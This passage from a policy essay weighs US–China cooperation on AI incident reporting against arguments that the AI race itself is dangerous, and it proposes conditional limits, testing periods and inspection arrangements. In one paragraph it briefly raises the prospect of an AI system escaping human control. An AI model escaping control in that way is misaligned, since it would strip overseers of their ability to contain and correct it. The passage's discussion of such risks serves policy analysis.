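Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du think narrow cooperation of this kind is the right aim. In *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026), they describe the competition as a prisoner's dilemma in which neither government will slow down because each fears the other. But both would suffer if an AI-enabled cyberattack spread through shared software and supply chains. The United States therefore has a reason to cooperate on containing such incidents even if it does not trust China, share its best models or slow its own development.

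The main strength of this approach is that it requires little of either government. It still faces a version of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, as Zhang and Du recognise. Reporting a failure makes everyone else safer but can also show attackers where the reporting side is vulnerable.

Katzke and Futerman see the race itself as the danger. They argue that competition moves researchers and money from controlling AI to making it more capable, and that very fast progress leaves no time to develop new methods of control. An incident channel would solve neither problem, and it would help only while people could still contain what had gone wrong, not after a system had escaped everyone's control. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* (2026) likewise warned that the race could drive humanity "off a cliff".

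Zhang and Du's proposals suit the cyber incidents that have already happened, while Katzke and Futerman's argument concerns a possible future loss of control. The two approaches also depend on each other more than the disagreement suggests. Better testing methods do little good if companies have only a few days to use them. If both countries required a month of testing before release, each would slow down slightly and the gap between them would stay about the same. Narrow cooperation could also give officials practice in checking each other's claims. The risk is that officials will cite the dialogue as proof that they have dealt with the danger.

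### Does reflection weaken only the side that practises it?

A sceptic could accept all this and still worry that Washington will question the race while Beijing keeps racing. Americans argue about AI in public and China's leaders do not, so Beijing can learn about American doubts more easily than Washington can learn about Chinese ones. Learning of American doubts may reassure Chinese leaders if they want to stop, but if they want to win, they will see that their rival may be about to slow down.

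But examining an assumption does not reduce a country's computing power or its lead. It may even show that the rival is more dangerous than officials had thought. A government becomes weaker only if it acts on its conclusions in a way that the rival can exploit, and it can choose steps that avoid this:

- **Do what makes sense anyway.** Protecting models from theft and testing weapons before fielding them help a country whether or not its rival does the same.
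- **Make larger limits conditional.** A limit on training could take effect only when the rival accepts the same limit and inspectors are in place.
- **Keep trials shorter than the lead.** As with a company's conditional pause, the country is then still ahead if nobody follows.
- **Prepare for inspection early.** Engineers can build and test monitoring devices while development continues at full speed.

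Governments could also begin to keep military AI out of the data centres that train the most advanced models, as Katzke and Futerman suggest. Inspectors could then enter those data centres without seeing military work, which would ease the trade-off. Separating the two could take years where the armed forces already use commercial data centres. If Washington and Beijing wait to start until they trust each other enough to sign a treaty, they will have to keep racing while they finish the separation.
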